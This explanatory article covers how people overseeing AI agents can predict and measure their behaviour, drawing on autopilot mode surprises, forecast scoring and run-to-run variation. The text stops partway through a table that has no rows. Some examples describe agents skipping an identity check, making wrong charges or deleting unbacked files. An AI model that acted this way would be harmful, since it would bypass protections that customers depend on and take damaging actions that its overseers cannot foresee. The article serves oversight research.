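# Predicting what an AI agent will do next: a problem for the people who oversee it

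## What it means to predict an automated system

An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and correcting what an automated system does. Pilots oversee autopilots, and control-room staff oversee power plants. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a series of actions with software tools. As they have spread, many people have become overseers without training, such as a programmer whose agent edits code or a clerk whose agent answers customers' mail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU's AI Act mandates human oversight as a primary means of reducing risk, and that industry guidelines tell users to review and double-check what AI systems produce.

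Overseeing an AI agent depends on predicting its actions. An overseer who learns of an action only after it has taken effect can no longer prevent the damage, and may be able to repair little of it if, for example, the agent has sent a payment or deleted a file that had no copy.

### Three levels of awareness

The usual vocabulary comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who published a theory of situation awareness in 1995. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

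A driver is coming up behind a bus at the curb. She sees the last passenger step aboard and the turn signal start to blink, which is perception. She understands that the bus is ready to leave, which is comprehension. She expects it to move into her lane within a couple of seconds, which is projection, and she lifts her foot off the accelerator. Another driver, with equally good eyes and the same knowledge of buses, gets only as far as comprehension and brakes when the bus moves. At 50 kilometers an hour a car covers about 14 meters a second, so if he reacts a second and a half later than she does, he travels about 21 meters further before reacting.

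An overseer can stop an action only by noticing it, deciding what to do, and responding before it takes effect. Someone who perceives and comprehends what a system is doing, but does not project what it will do next, can notice an action when it begins at the earliest. That leaves enough time to intervene when a tank takes an hour to overfill, but a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second has to be stopped before it runs.

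### What pilots could not predict

People had trouble predicting automated systems long before AI agents. Airliners of the 1980s carried flight management systems, computers that fly the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. These systems are rule-based automation, meaning that every action follows from rules engineers wrote. The rules are grouped into modes, and the current mode determines how the system responds to a given input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares a cockpit mode to the setting on a universal remote. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote is still in TV mode.

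The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757 in the late 1980s. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to rate the same two statements and got much the same results. They also asked for detailed accounts of surprises the pilots had experienced. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire replied, all from one airline, so the accounts are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

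Vertical navigation, the function that manages climbs and descents, caused the most trouble. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate what it would do to stay on that path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For instance, a system holding a chosen rate of descent might switch modes when the airspeed drifted out of range, and the rate of descent could then change dramatically.

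In one crew's account of such a surprise, controllers told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the displayed point for starting its descent, it stayed level, although the automation was fully engaged. By the time the crew had worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves. The aircraft was now well above the computer's calculated path, and the computer took it down at 6,000 feet a minute, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The system had worked correctly throughout, but the pilots had the wrong expectation and discovered this only from the aircraft's behavior.

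Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call these events automation surprises: the automation acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew did not expect. Extending a list of Wiener's, they give the questions pilots ask when describing such incidents: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?", "What will it do next?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The first three closely match Endsley's levels, and the pilots had trouble with all of them. Crews generally noticed their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend or climbed through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then, there could be too little time to recover.

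Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do, and the user's mental model of it has gaps. A mental model is a person's working picture of a system, used to predict how the system will respond. It doesn't have to match the system's inner workings, but its predictions have to be right. For example, someone who turns a thermostat to its maximum to warm a room faster is treating it like a tap, which releases more water the further it is opened. Most thermostats only switch the heating on or off, so the room warms no faster.

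### Why a pilot can, in principle, run out of surprises

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe examined pilots' mental models of automation in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave airline pilots written accounts of events in which a properly working system had done something unexpected, and asked for the cause. They had usable answers from 178 pilots, each of whom saw three of the five scenarios. The share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable ranged from 83% for the simplest scenario to 21% for one about a missed altitude restriction during descent. Rank, years of flying, flight hours and time on automated aircraft did not predict who explained the events correctly. The pilots also seemed unaware of how much they were missing, since only eight rated their knowledge of automation as small or very small.

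The pilots answering the questionnaire had time to think and knew that something odd had happened, which made the task easier than predicting the automation's behavior in flight. But they had no displays to look at, and some scenarios may have concerned aircraft they did not fly, which would have made it harder. The ranking of the scenarios is probably more reliable than the percentages.

For the comparison with AI agents, it matters more that the researchers could mark the answers at all, because each event had a cause that followed from the system's logic. In one scenario, the pilot enters a higher altitude and the aircraft climbs. Just as the system switches into the mode that captures the target altitude, controllers assign a lower one. The pilot enters it, but the aircraft keeps climbing. About half the pilots correctly explained that the system does not respond to new altitude entries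 in capture mode. A pilot who knows that rule will no longer be surprised by the event on any flight.

Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches a target or fails to. This is a lot to learn, but it is finite. A pilot who had learned it all and could see the data the system was using would be surprised only by a broken part, such as a faulty sensor.

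No real pilot reaches that point. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods observe that every added option increases what the supervisor has to know and keep track of. Training managers told them that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to learn than airlines had for training. Sarter and Woods doubted that more training would solve a problem caused by complexity, and called for simpler modes and for displays that show what should happen next and when.

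Knowing the rules also does not help an overseer who isn't watching the system. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee, describes how people who monitor highly automated systems lose situation awareness, partly because they turn to other tasks when the automation frees them to. More reliable automation makes this worse, since the overseer has less reason to look. The committee concluded that greater transparency helps only when the person is paying attention to the system.

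Still, the pilot's problem has a solution on paper. Somebody wrote the rules, and a patient reader could learn them.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent has no such rulebook. At its center is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce further text. Around the model sits a layer of ordinary software, and the two work in a loop:

1. The software gives the model a record containing the user's instruction, a description of the available tools, and everything that has happened so far.
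2. The model produces text. Some of it may be a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool: open this file, search for this phrase, run this command.
3. The software carries out the request.
4. The software adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again with the longer record.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool request, when the software reaches a limit, or when a person stops it. A run is one attempt at a task, from instruction to end, and its trajectory is the ordered list of actions in it.

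Suppose an overseer asks an agent to free up space on a full server. The agent first lists the largest folders, including one named "backup_old". It might then open that folder, delete it, or ask the overseer about it. No programmer wrote code that specifies which of these it will do. The folder's name, the wording of the instruction, and the model's training all influence the choice. If the agent deletes the folder, it may do so only seconds after listing it, so an overseer who wanted to prevent the deletion would have to predict it from a list of folder names.

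Mitchell and colleagues write that developers build agents to work across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible action sequences and failures in advance. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, but this claim follows from how agents are designed. People buy agents to act without an immediately preceding instruction, which is the first of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise. The pilots' questions also arise with agents, and Mitchell and colleagues write that why an agent chose a tool or changed course can be effectively unanswerable in practice. Mauro and colleagues knew the correct answers for the autopilot, but often nobody knows them for an agent.

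One could object that a language model is a machine following rules too. That is true, and it doesn't help. The rules are arithmetic on an enormous quantity of learned numbers, and no one can read off from them a list of modes for an overseer to study. The overseer has to build a mental model from the agent's behavior, and four things get in the way:

- The same instruction in the same starting conditions can lead to different actions on different runs, a property called non-determinism.
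- The agent's skill is jagged, with failures on tasks that people find easy beside successes on tasks that they find hard, so a person's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide.
- A change in the wording of an instruction that looks trivial to the person who makes it can change what the agent does.
- The agent's planning is opaque, because the plan can change with every new result and the text in which the model sets out its reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

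### Awareness that goes out of date

All four obstacles make it hard to form a correct expectation. Another difficulty is that a correct expectation may not last long. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using the theory of team situation awareness, which extends Endsley's three levels from one person to several who depend on each other.

In that theory, a team coordinates well when its members perceive, comprehend and project in compatible ways. They do this through shared mental models, which they build in training, in briefings and by working together. When events contradict someone's expectation, the team notices, talks and adjusts, and each correction should bring the members' models closer together. Lou and colleagues point out that the theory assumes the thing being modeled stays reasonably fixed, since otherwise the corrections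 would not converge.

An agent's behavior may change over time. Within a run, each tool result can redirect the plan, sometimes faster than a person can follow. Between runs, the developer may update the model, someone may change its standing instructions or give it new tools, and stored memory of earlier sessions may alter what it treats as important. Lou and colleagues use the term "corrective obsolescence" for cases where an overseer fixes a misunderstanding but the fix loses its value because the agent's priorities have since shifted. Another result is "oversight decoupling", in which the person correctly understands where the task stands but loses control over how the agent is pursuing it. Coherent, well-argued output makes this harder to detect, because the person takes it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

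An agent might be asked to make a slow website faster. Its overseer reads its plan to compress the images, agrees, and could at that point predict its next ten actions fairly well. The agent then finds that the images are already small, so it turns to the database, and later to removing features that load slowly. An hour later, the overseer still knows the goal and can see that the pages load faster, but the original prediction is no longer useful. No one made a mistake that would have prompted a second look.

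Lou and colleagues offer a commentary and no data. Their claim that a correct projection can become outdated during a run hardly needs an experiment, given how the loop works. They also suggest that repeated interaction may widen the gap between person and agent, because early outputs anchor the person's thinking and later ones build on them. This should count as a hypothesis, since they support it mostly with studies of people taking advice from algorithms and list it among the questions for future research.

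Human colleagues also change their plans, but Lou and colleagues argue that norms and accountability constrain them; a colleague who abandons an agreed plan is expected to mention it. The autopilot's uncommanded mode changes also left pilots with an outdated understanding of its state. But those changes followed fixed rules, so a pilot who knew the rules and looked at the instruments could work out the new state, whereas an agent's overseer has to find out again what the agent is trying to do.

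Lou and colleagues expect routine tasks to tolerate a temporary mismatch between what the person anticipates and what the agent does. They argue that in complex or open-ended tasks, early steps constrain later ones, and a small difference in interpretation can grow into a large one.

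## Choosing what to predict and scoring the predictions

An overseer can't predict everything an agent will do, and much of it doesn't matter, so the first step is to decide which behaviors are worth predicting.

Imagine an airline whose agent handles changes to bookings. A traveler writes that she wants to move her Thursday flight to Friday morning. The supervisor responsible for the agent could try to predict five things about the run:

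- **Success.** Will the traveler end up with a seat on a Friday morning flight at the correct price?
- **Kinds of action.** Which tools will the agent use, such as looking up a booking, searching for flights or charging a card?
- **Order.** Will it confirm who she is before it opens the booking, and read the fare rules before it quotes a price?
- **Side effects.** What else will change? She might lose a seat she paid extra for, or the agent might cancel her return flight.
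- **Cost.** How many steps, how much computing and how much time will the run take?

The kinds of action are the easiest to predict. The agent has only the tools the airline gave it, and it can't move a booking without looking it up and finding another flight. These limits also fix part of the order, because the search has to come before the change. But the agent can quote a price without first reading the fare rules. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 language models five times on each task. The agents were more consistent in which kinds of action they took than in the order they took them.

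Side effects are harder to predict, because they depend on details of the booking that the supervisor may never see. Some of the tasks in that study came from a simulated airline help desk, where the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The amount of computing that agents used also varied a lot between runs of the same task, especially on open-ended research tasks.

An agent can complete its task and still do something wrong along the way. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered the booking reference. A supervisor who had predicted only success would be right and would have no reason to look further, even though anyone who guessed a reference number could get past the check the same way.

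What is worth predicting depends on what the supervisor can do with the forecast. A forecast of success helps her choose which finished jobs to check, and a forecast of wrong charges helps her decide where the agent must wait for approval. Predicting the order of steps matters mainly where one step protects another, as the identity check protects the account. New users seem to worry about more than success. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes participants who had never used an agent and hesitated to send a prompt because they feared unnecessary and excessive results. The paper calls this "prompt gambling".

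### Writing the forecast down

A useful forecast names an event that someone can check afterwards. For example, "the agent will charge something other than the fare difference" is easier to settle than "the agent will handle the payment badly". A forecast of how many resources the agent will use needs a threshold, such as "more than 20 tool calls". The forecaster writes the forecast down before the run and gives its probability as a number, because people attach different probabilities to words like "likely", a finding that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) draws from decades of research on decisions.

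Carlini (2023) made a game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, in which players forecast how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do on various questions. He had noticed that many people spoke very confidently about what language models could do, and suspected that most of them didn't know.

When the agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, a forecast of 0.7 for the rebooking means that about seven in ten such runs would succeed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates this expected success rate from the chance that one particular response, already produced, is correct. An overseer deciding whether to hand over a task needs the expected rate, because the run hasn't happened yet.

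### Scoring it

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score. For $N$ forecasts, let $p_i$ be the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

The score rewards honest forecasts. Suppose an event really has probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$. Her expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. She can only affect the first term, which is smallest when she says exactly what she believes. No amount of skill can lower the second term. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its runs at a task, someone who knows this rate exactly will still average 0.21 on forecasts of single runs.

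Two further measures show where a score comes from. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, sort the forecasts into $B$ groups with similar probabilities. In group $b$, compare the average forecast $\bar{p}_b$ with the share of events that happened, $\bar{y}_b$, and weight the gap by the group's size $n_b$:

$$\text{Calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

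Discrimination is the ability to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. To measure it, pair every success with every failure and find the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, counting ties as half:

$$\text{Discrimination} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{successes} \times \text{failures}}$$

Ranking at random gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

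Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks. Forecaster A knows only the overall success rate, so he predicts a 0.8 chance of success for every task. Forecaster B can partly tell which tasks the agent will complete. She predicts 0.95 for 80 of the tasks, and the agent completes 76 of them. She predicts 0.2 for the other 20, and the agent completes 4.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
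| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Failures found by checking 20 tasks | about 4 | 16 |

A's score is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. B's squared errors total 3.8 on the tasks she rated at 0.95 and 3.2 on those she rated at 0.2, so her score over the 100 tasks is $7/100 = 0.07$.

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but B is much more useful to an overseer who has time to check only 20 tasks. A's forecasts give no reason to pick one task over another, so 20 checks will find about 4 of the 20 failures and miss about 16 among the 80 unchecked tasks. If the overseer instead checks the 20 tasks that B gave a 0.2 chance of success, they will find 16 failures and miss only 4. Finding 16 failures with A's forecasts would take about 80 checks.

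A forecaster can also rank tasks well with inaccurate probabilities. A third forecaster who says 0.5 for every task that will succeed and 0.4 for every task that will fail gets a Brier score of 0.232, worse than A's, but checking the 20 tasks she rates lowest finds every failure. Something similar happens with models' ratings of their own confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a model rated its chances on 87 conjectures at 0.617 on average and resolved only 10.3% of them, though it tended to give higher ratings to the ones it resolved.

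An overseer choosing what to check should therefore care most about discrimination. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the probability itself, such as letting the agent act alone when the probability is above 0.95. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts, because if 20 tasks each have a 0.2 chance of success, anywhere from two to six successes would be unsurprising.

Forecasts may improve without any insight into individual tasks. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for information, compares forecasts on 1,632 labeled test items. Forecasting with one overall success rate gave a Brier score of 0.215, and using a separate past success rate for each type of task improved it to 0.184. The rates came from only 120 earlier questions, so an overseer with a modest log of past runs, sorted by type, could do the same.

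The score also depends on how hard the tasks are, so it should be compared with a baseline. Someone who always predicts the actual overall success rate scores 0.16 when 80% of tasks succeed and under 0.05 when 95% do. On one type of question in *SearchHorizonBench*, where agents succeeded more than 95% of the time, predicting that type's past success rate scored 0.039 and a more elaborate forecast scored 0.058.

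Forecasts that an overseer revises during a run need a different baseline, based on how long the run has lasted. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares agents' confidence at each step with a rule that ranks early steps above late ones. Because successful and failed attempts differ in length, the rule distinguished them better than the untrained agents did, scoring 0.68 or more against about 0.65. An overseer who grows more pessimistic during a long run may therefore be responding only to its length.

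### When people can predict a complex system

These scores measure a forecast after the fact. They leave open whether people can make good forecasts about a system whose rules nobody can read. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that they can, if and only if the system meets three conditions:

- It is *available*, meaning that the concept behind its behavior is familiar and comes to mind in that setting.
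- It is *compact*, meaning that the concept forms a single idea in the person's mind.
- It is *aligned*, meaning that the system applies the concept as the person would. This use of the word is narrower than the one in AI safety, which concerns a system's goals and values.

A program that sorts photos into dogs and cats is available, compact and aligned, even if it contains millions of learned numbers. A program that separates crows from ravens isn't available to most people. One that flags ten unrelated dog breeds isn't compact, and a dog-and-cat sorter that often gets it wrong isn't aligned.

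To test the theory, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and gave each of them one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants saw a feed that the algorithm had sorted, with posts it ranked very high at the top and very low at the bottom, but got no description of how it worked. After studying the feed for at least a minute, they answered ten practice questions with feedback and then 30 test questions without it. Each question showed two new posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would get half right.

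The researchers decided in advance which conditions each algorithm met. The five that met all three ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, how factual they sounded, or writing quality. Language models rated the posts for the last two, so those algorithms were internally complex. Other algorithms were simple to compute but failed a condition, such as one that ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. The researchers sometimes swapped some of the rankings at random to break alignment.

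Participants were right 85% of the time with the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time with the rest. They were right 79.6% of the time with the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6% with the easiest in the second, so the groups did not overlap. The percentages below are estimates for each combination of conditions, calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression. They describe a typical participant, so the top one differs a little from the raw average.

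| Available | Compact | Aligned | Example of a ranking rule | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Newest first | 89% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Most likes, with random swaps | 58% |
| No | Yes | Yes | Highest share of commas | 58% |
| No | No | Yes | A sum of three grammatical measures | 58% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | 53% |
| No | Yes | No | Most first-person pronouns, with random swaps | 53% |
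| Yes | No | No | Four conservative values, rated by a weak model | 49% |
| No | No | No | The grammatical sum, with random swaps | 48% |

Meeting two conditions helped hardly more than meeting one. Accuracy jumped only when all three were present.

After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two of the researchers rated how well each description matched the real rule. People with a complete match predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, those with a strong match 90%, and those with no match 55%. So people who understood the rule rarely had trouble applying it, but few understood it. Only 133 of the 1,250 had a strong or complete match, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three conditions.

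The rest mostly relied on familiar ideas. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other engagement figures, 44% believed that it used them. More than 50 people described adding features to their theory after practice questions had proved it wrong, which often left them with a list like "views, retweets, date posted" and no way to combine its items. Such a theory is hard to refute and of little use for prediction.

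### Are the three conditions necessary and sufficient?

An earlier version of the experiment, which Popowski and colleagues report in an appendix, seemed to contradict the claim that all three are *necessary*. One algorithm ranked posts by likes divided by views. The researchers had classed it as not compact, yet participants predicted it significantly better than chance. They found that many of these participants had the wrong rule in mind, but that their rules happened to agree with the algorithm on those posts. In a follow-up, the researchers chose posts without such coincidences, and accuracy fell. They left this algorithm out of the main experiment, partly because of the coincidences and partly because a rule that combines two quantities is a borderline case.

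Their explanation is convincing, but it weakens "necessary" in practice, because such coincidences are common. In the main experiment, one participant put the shorter post on top and got 87% right, although her algorithm used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. About 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. An overseer can also predict well from a wrong theory, until a case comes up where the theory and the agent's behavior differ.

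The claim that the conditions are *sufficient* is partly true by definition. If a person has the right concept and the algorithm applies it as the person would, the person's predictions must be right. The experiment also showed, for five algorithms, that people can find a single familiar concept from a few dozen examples without anyone naming it. Each question compared a post from near the top of the ranking with one from near the bottom, and pairs from the middle would have been harder.

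There is also less evidence for the claim than 1,250 participants might suggest, because the theory is about kinds of algorithms and the study tested only 25. The regression doesn't account for differences between algorithms that meet the same conditions, yet participants predicted the ranking by likes significantly better than each of the other four algorithms that met all three. The gap between the two groups is too wide for such differences alone to explain, but the theory needs testing on other systems, as Popowski and colleagues say.

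### From one ranking to many steps

The result means that complexity alone doesn't make an AI agent unpredictable. A supervisor can predict that a language model will rate a rambling, misspelled post as badly written without knowing how the model works. If the airline's agent always offers the cheapest Friday flight before noon, she can predict its offer from the timetable. If it offers the "best" flight based on price, layovers and the traveler's loyalty points, the idea is no longer compact, and she may weigh those factors differently than the agent does.

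The ranking task leaves out most of what makes agents hard to oversee, though. Each algorithm made one kind of decision, between two options, and stayed the same throughout. An agent chooses among many actions, and each choice changes the situation for the next one. Someone who predicted each step correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get ten steps in a row right only about 20% of the time. Overseers mainly need to predict errors, and Popowski and colleagues expect their theory to need extending before it covers them, because predicting an error often requires knowing what a system does when it fails to achieve its goal.

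*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on longer sequences. The researchers showed 25 people the first 20 moves of a figure on a grid, steered by another person following a simple script, and asked them to predict its next five moves. They also ran the test with figures controlled by a program. A system they built for comparison, which writes small programs to explain the observed moves and uses them to predict the next ones, did about as well as the people overall. People were much better at predicting scripts such as "patrol the grid clockwise" or "move all pink blocks to the corner", while the system did better on some repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The scripts people predicted better look like familiar, single ideas, which fits the theory, although Jha and colleagues weren't testing it.

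The grid offered only six actions, and the scripts were short. Jha and colleagues also tried their system on language-model agents doing household chores in a simulator. They tested only predictions of the next tool choice, because the runs varied too much in length for a consistent test over several steps, and they did not ask people to predict. When they forced the system to describe these agents as a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, its predictions got significantly worse. This kind of description, which resembles an autopilot's modes, had worked well for the scripted figures.

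Overseers with longer experience of an agent might understand it better than Popowski's participants, who spent only a few minutes with a feed. The little evidence there is suggests that gaps in their understanding remain. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents replayed parts of their own past sessions with three different agents, and 15 agreed that this taught them something new about the agents. They may not have used all three before, so the result doesn't show how well they knew the agents they normally used.

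## Measuring how much an agent varies from run to run

Watching an agent do a task once shows an overseer only one way the task can go. The airline's agent might check a traveler's identity on Monday and skip the check on Tuesday, even though the request, booking and rules are the same. How well anyone can forecast the next run depends on how much the runs differ, which an overseer can measure by having the agent repeat tasks.

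### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model gives every possible token a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

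$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose an agent clearing a full server has only two plausible next tokens, "open" and "delete", and "open" scores higher by 2. At temperature 1, "open" has a probability of 0.88, so about one run in eight starts deleting. At 0.5 the probability rises to 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. "Temperature zero" means the software always takes the token with the highest score.

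Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

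The differences come from arithmetic:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 vanishes in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.
2. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
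3. The software splits long sums among a chip's processors differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the same numbers in a different order.
4. The tokens' scores come out very slightly different. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one may win.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause is changing batch size, although engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. A graphics chip that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same result each time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would repeat itself too, but no user controls what other users send. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical. The change made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, a set of requests that had taken 26 seconds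 took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same idea into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. Someone who rents a model over the internet usually can't make this change.

The agent's surroundings also change between runs. Search results appear in a different order, a flight sells out, or a web page takes a second longer to load and the agent reads it before it has finished.

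Small differences between runs can then grow, because the text a model writes becomes part of its later input. An agent that has written "check what is in backup_old" will probably continue differently from one that has written "find old files to remove". According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), pairs of runs on the same task typically diverge within the first few tokens, and they can diverge even at temperature zero. In one of the paper's examples, the runs diverged at token 94 of the model's reasoning, followed different strategies and ended with opposite outcomes. Longer runs have more steps at which this can happen. If each step had a 2% chance of taking the agent in a materially different direction, 90% of 5-step runs would stay on the original course, but only 36% of 50-step runs would.

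### Counting successes

The simplest measure is the success rate on a single task. If an agent succeeds on $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is $\hat{p} = c/n$.

Two further measures concern several runs together. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

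$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs, but the probability that it succeeds in all eight is only 0.43.

Programmers were already using pass@k, because a programmer with good tests can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result the first time. They estimate both measures from $n$ recorded runs, of which $c$ succeeded:

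$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimate of pass^k, the probability that $k$ runs all succeed, is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs, picked from the $n$ observed, in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeeded, there are ten possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, and that method overestimates pass^2 on average. The group-based estimate needs at least $k$ runs, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8 this way.

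Yao and colleagues average these estimates over tasks. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of their simulated retail requests on a single try, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of completing each task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes the same criticism of the time horizons published by the organization METR, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete half the time. A model that succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks might use a consistent strategy, or it might succeed completely on some runs and fail badly on others.

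### Scoring the consistency of outcomes

The measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for this is outcome consistency, or how far an agent always succeeds or always fails on the same task. A task on which the agent has a success rate of $\hat{p}$ scores

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

and the agent's overall score, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a single run's result, $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. A task the agent passes half the time scores 0, and a task with the same result every time scores 1, even if the agent always fails it, since an overseer can predict that result perfectly.

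The chance that two runs of a task end the same way is $(1+C_{\text{out}})/2$, where $C_{\text{out}}$ is the consistency score. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, its score is 0.64 and two runs end the same way 82% of the time.

Suppose two agents have ten tasks each. The first succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while the second always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth.

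| | 90% on every task | Nine sure successes, one sure failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | over 0.999 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Best possible Brier score | 0.09 | 0 |

The last row connects consistency to forecast scoring. The part of the Brier score that no forecaster can lower averages $(1-C_{\text{out}})/4$ over the tasks, so an overseer can use the consistency score to calculate the lowest Brier score that anyone forecasting the agent's success could expect.

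The second agent's overseer can give the tenth task to a person and leave the other nine alone. The first agent's overseer has no single task to reassign, and would have to check the results of all ten to catch the failures.

### Scoring the order of actions and the cost

Two runs can both succeed by taking very different steps. Rabanser and colleagues compare the trajectories of every pair of runs on a task in two ways.

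For the types of action, they work out what share of each run's actions belongs to each type. They then compare the two sets of shares $p$ and $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q_a\log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}$$

The distance between two runs' shares of each type of action is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. For the order of actions, the distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Each consistency score is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of runs and all tasks.

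Suppose the airline's agent usually checks the traveler's identity, looks up the booking, searches for flights, reads the fare rules and changes the booking. On another run it reads the fare rules before it searches for flights. On a third run it skips the identity check. Compared with the usual run, these score:

| | Types of action | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|
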